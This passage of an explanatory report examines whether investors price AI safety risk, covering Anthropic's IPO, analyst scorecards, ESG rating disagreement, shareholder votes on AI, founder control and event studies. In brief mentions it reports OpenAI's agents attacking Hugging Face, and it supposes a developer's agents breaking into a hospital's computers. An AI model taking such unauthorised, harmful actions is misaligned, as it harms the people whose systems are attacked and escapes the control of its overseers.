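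The opening price also reflected the views of relatively few owners. Anthropic's offering covered only about 7% of its outstanding shares. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders were barred from selling for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and other large holders for up to 365, although about 3.6 billion shares could be sold earlier. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. These employees know more than anyone about Anthropic's safety work, but those who had doubts could do little to lower the price by selling.

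The price then fell below $83 on November 24, reached a low of $73.85 the next day and closed at $121.04 on December 3, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). That is a 64% rise from the low in just over a week, while the safety sections of the prospectus stayed the same. If careful readers had applied a 5% discount for safety risks, it would have taken about $6 off a $121 share, too little to detect among swings of that size.

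### How analysts treat safety

Analysts do read prospectuses, and many investors rely on their work. Harrison Rolfes covers Anthropic for PitchBook, a research firm owned by Morningstar. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he calls models that misbehave "a real investment risk", but treats their misbehavior as an operational problem that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. He expects it to cost investors money through lawsuits, regulation, security spending, slower sales or a loss of customers' trust.

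Rolfes told investors to look in the prospectus for material safety incidents, how Anthropic governs, tests and monitors its models, and signs that stronger safeguards could delay products. Supporters of required disclosure want companies to report similar information. But when the interviewer asked what he would watch for most, he named the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service), the number of users and the cost of serving them.

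His scorecard has the same priorities. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, rated the company on five dimensions four months before the prospectus became public.

| Dimension | Weight | Anthropic's score out of 10 | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Lasting advantage over rivals | 20% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Governance | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | 1.3 |
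| Independence from computing suppliers | 15% | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 8.2 |

None of the scorecard's five scores measures safety. The governance score comes closest, but it concerns who controls the company and whether its public mission might limit shareholders' rights. Anthropic scored 8.2 on governance, OpenAI 4.8 and xAI 5.0, so a reader might mistake these for safety scores and conclude that Anthropic is the safest of the three.

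Adding safety would not change the total much unless it had a large weight. If it counted for 10% and the other weights shrank in proportion, a safety score of 2 would lower Anthropic's total to about 7.6, and a perfect score would raise it to about 8.4. By comparison, Rolfes estimated that a gross margin below 35% would make the company worth at least 70% less than its $965 billion valuation at the time.

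Sustainalytics, another Morningstar business, rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks and gives safety more attention. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI on six dimensions of trustworthy AI, including transparency, accountability, and risk and safety. The comparison is meant to help investors spot regulatory and governance risks before they affect revenue. An investor could get two quite different assessments of Anthropic from the same corporate group, depending on which report they read.

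Investors can learn even less about safety from estimates of the share price. The Tech Portal reports that Morningstar estimates fair value at $92 and that Melius Research has a two-year target of $155. Investors can't tell from either number alone how much, if anything, the analysts allowed for an accident.

### How far ratings disagree

Investors who can't judge safety themselves might want a rating firm to do it for them, but the record of ESG ratings suggests that different firms would reach different answers. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six firms, including Sustainalytics, using correlations, where 1 means two firms' scores move perfectly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

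The correlations between pairs of ESG raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At the average correlation, one rater's scores explain only about 29% of the variation in another's (0.54 squared). Credit ratings from Moody's and S&P, by comparison, have a correlation above 0.9. The ESG raters agreed most about the environment, at 0.53 on average, and less about social issues (0.42) and governance (0.30), the two areas where AI safety would most likely belong.

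Differences in how the firms measured each topic accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which topics they covered accounted for 38%, and differences in the weights they gave each topic accounted for 6%. In AI, one firm might measure safety by a developer's published policies and another by its reported incidents. Anthropic would probably do well on the first measure and poorly on the second, partly because it publishes its own failures.

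More disclosure may not make raters agree. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Raters of those companies had more facts to choose from. A rule that set a standard way to measure something, such as the share of deployments a developer monitors, might reduce the disagreement. But raters can agree and still be wrong, as credit rating agencies were about many of the mortgage securities they gave top ratings before the financial crisis.

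### What large funds ask for

Some of the largest funds have asked companies for more information about AI. In 2023 Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said that boards should take responsibility for AI and that companies should explain how they use it and manage its risks. In February 2024 the fund and Legal & General, a large British investor, backed a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote.

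Shareholders who meet ownership requirements can put proposals like this on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. Most ask for a report, and the company can usually ignore the result, but a large vote in favor is embarrassing. In 2021, Microsoft's shareholders approved a proposal that led to a report on its sexual harassment policies, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*.

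Morningstar found that 15 shareholder proposals on AI averaged 30% support after adjustment in 2024, compared with 16% for environmental and social proposals overall, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Investor pressure mounting on ‘big tech’ to address ethical risks*. Average unadjusted support for AI proposals across US companies fell from 22.6% in 2024 to 14.7% in 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proxy Season Highlights* (2025). Among the four developers in the table below, Microsoft had the highest result in 2024. PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* records 36.19% of votes there in favor of a report on the ethics of using outside data to train AI.

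The most recent vote results are in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, which advises institutions on how to vote, and in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Microsoft (2025) published its own results. The table shows the main votes, including those cast by controlling shareholders.

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
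| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 17.6% (2024), 9.3% (2026) | PRI; *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
| Alphabet | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 7.4% (2024), 3.7% (2026) | PRI; *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
| Alphabet | Report on data used for AI | 12.3% (2025), 12.2% (2026) | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
| Meta | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 16.7% (2024) | PRI |
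| Meta | Report on data used for AI | 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) | Glass Lewis |
| Amazon | Outside review of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | 10.3% (2025) | PRI |
| Amazon | Report on data centers and climate commitments | 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026) | Glass Lewis |
| Microsoft | Report on data used for AI | 36.2% (2024), 13.4% (2025) | PRI; Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Report on human rights due diligence | 26.3% (2025) | Microsoft |

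None of these proposals covered dangerous capabilities, failed safety tests or the chance of a catastrophe. The votes therefore show how investors felt about misinformation, training data and energy use, but are only weak evidence of how they would respond to a proposal on the safety of frontier models.

Investors can also have good reasons to vote no. Glass Lewis thinks they are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. An Amazon proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI got 0.001% of the vote. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the audit committee proposal, which may be one reason support halved. Large funds can raise concerns with managers privately, and those conversations don't show up in vote totals.

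Getting a proposal onto the ballot has become harder. For the 2026 season, SEC staff mostly stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that submissions across US companies fell from 951 to about 789. Of the 12 proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025, four still reached a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. According to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026), the SEC is moving to end its oversight of shareholder proposals, though Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right to submit them through 2027.

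The ballot for Microsoft's 2026 meeting on December 8 again includes the human rights proposal, which concerns whether customers such as armed forces misuse the company's AI and cloud services. The shareholders who filed it own more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million a year earlier, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

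### How founders outvote other shareholders

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about 53% of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's. They own special shares with ten votes each. Alphabet's Class B shares, which insiders own almost entirely, make up 6.9% of all its shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. If Page and Brin both oppose a proposal at Alphabet, or Zuckerberg opposes one at Meta, it will fail even if every other voting share supports it.

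Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, but outsiders can estimate how holders of shares other than Class B voted. In 2026 shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on the proposal about AI data, 1.51 billion of them in favor. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes were against it, holders of other shares cast 4.01 billion votes, about 38% of them in favor. The same method gives about 29% for the misinformation proposal and 11% for the one on the audit committee.

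Support among independent investors was higher in 2024. Open MIC, a nonprofit, filed misinformation proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Its *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) reports independent support of 45.7% at Alphabet and 56.3% at Meta. Its earlier *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* gives 53.6% for Meta, so one of the two Meta figures may have swapped digits. Either way, a majority of Meta's independent votes went to a proposal that officially got less than 17%.

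No shareholder has a majority at Amazon or Microsoft, so founder control does not explain the low votes for these proposals there. Investors could have passed them, but most chose not to vote for them.

Shareholders have even less power at Anthropic, where a single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. If all the public shareholders voted for an outside audit of Anthropic's safety controls and the founders voted against it, the proposal would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%.

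This arrangement also makes it hard for shareholders to push Anthropic to move faster. On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make Anthropic's systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders also can't make him keep that promise.

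Investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed its cash, so it may well need to raise more money from investors. That gives them some influence, though they may use it to demand faster growth.

### Index funds

Index funds can't threaten to sell, because they must hold the shares in the index they track. Anthropic joins the Russell 1000 on December 14 and the Nasdaq 100 on December 21, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). Nasdaq's rules let a large new company into the Nasdaq 100 after only 15 trading days. The index consists of large companies outside finance, and a poor safety record doesn't keep a company out.

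JPMorgan expects index funds to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares when it joins the Nasdaq 100. Investment products with more than $800 billion track the index, so someone with $1,000 in such a fund would own roughly $16 of Anthropic, even if they had read nothing about the company. Anthropic's shares rose 8.3% on December 3, the day Nasdaq announced the change. Some of that rise probably came from traders who expected the funds to buy, although this demand doesn't guarantee a gain. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% the day it joined in July.

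Index fund managers can still vote and talk to companies. They have some reason to, since a fund that owns the whole market loses value when one company harms the others. But one fund manager rarely has many votes at a company its founders control. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside shareholder in Alphabet, had 2.5% of the votes in 2026.

### Share prices after safety incidents

Share prices could show whether investors respond to safety news as it arrives. Economists test this with event studies, which compare a share's actual return with the return expected without the news. Suppose a listed developer announces that its agents have broken into a hospital's computers, and its shares fall 6% that day while the market falls 2%. If the shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, economists would have expected them to fall 3% without the news. The remaining 3% fall is the "abnormal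 return". For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of $45 billion.

The change in share price would measure what investors expect the break-in to cost them, not the harm to patients. An incident might even raise the share price if investors were more impressed by the model's abilities than worried about its behavior.

In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, Reuters reported. This is one of the best-known price falls after an AI failure, but it had little to do with danger. Investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had announced an AI version of Bing the day before. Google also held an event about its own AI search plans on the day of the fall, so the effect of the error is hard to separate from the effect of the other news.

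*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that companies lost about 1% of their market value on average when attackers took customers' financial information. The loss was much larger than the direct costs of the attack, so investors apparently also lowered their expectations for the companies' future. Investors may react the same way to a serious AI incident that damages customers' trust.

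A single incident is usually too little evidence to tell whether investors reacted. If a company's shares typically move by 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a fall of 1% after an incident could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 unrelated incidents would reduce this noise to about 0.2%, so researchers could detect an average fall of 0.4% or more. The 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched to listed companies are enough for such a study, but most were minor. A small average reaction to minor incidents wouldn't show how investors would react to a major one.

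The most serious incidents so far happened at companies that had no public share price at the time. OpenAI was private when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and so was Anthropic when a US government directive made it withdraw its Fable 5 model worldwide within days of launch. Morningstar Sustainalytics describes a swing in Anthropic's valuation after the withdrawal. Anthropic couldn't sell the model, which gave investors a clear financial reason to react, so the swing is better evidence that they fear regulators than that they judged the model's safety themselves.

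Microsoft's share price is a poor substitute for OpenAI's. If an incident cut OpenAI's value by $85 billion, about a tenth of PitchBook's June figure, Microsoft's quarter stake would lose about $21 billion. That is about 0.6% of Microsoft's $3.5 trillion value, which is less than many large companies' shares move on an ordinary day.
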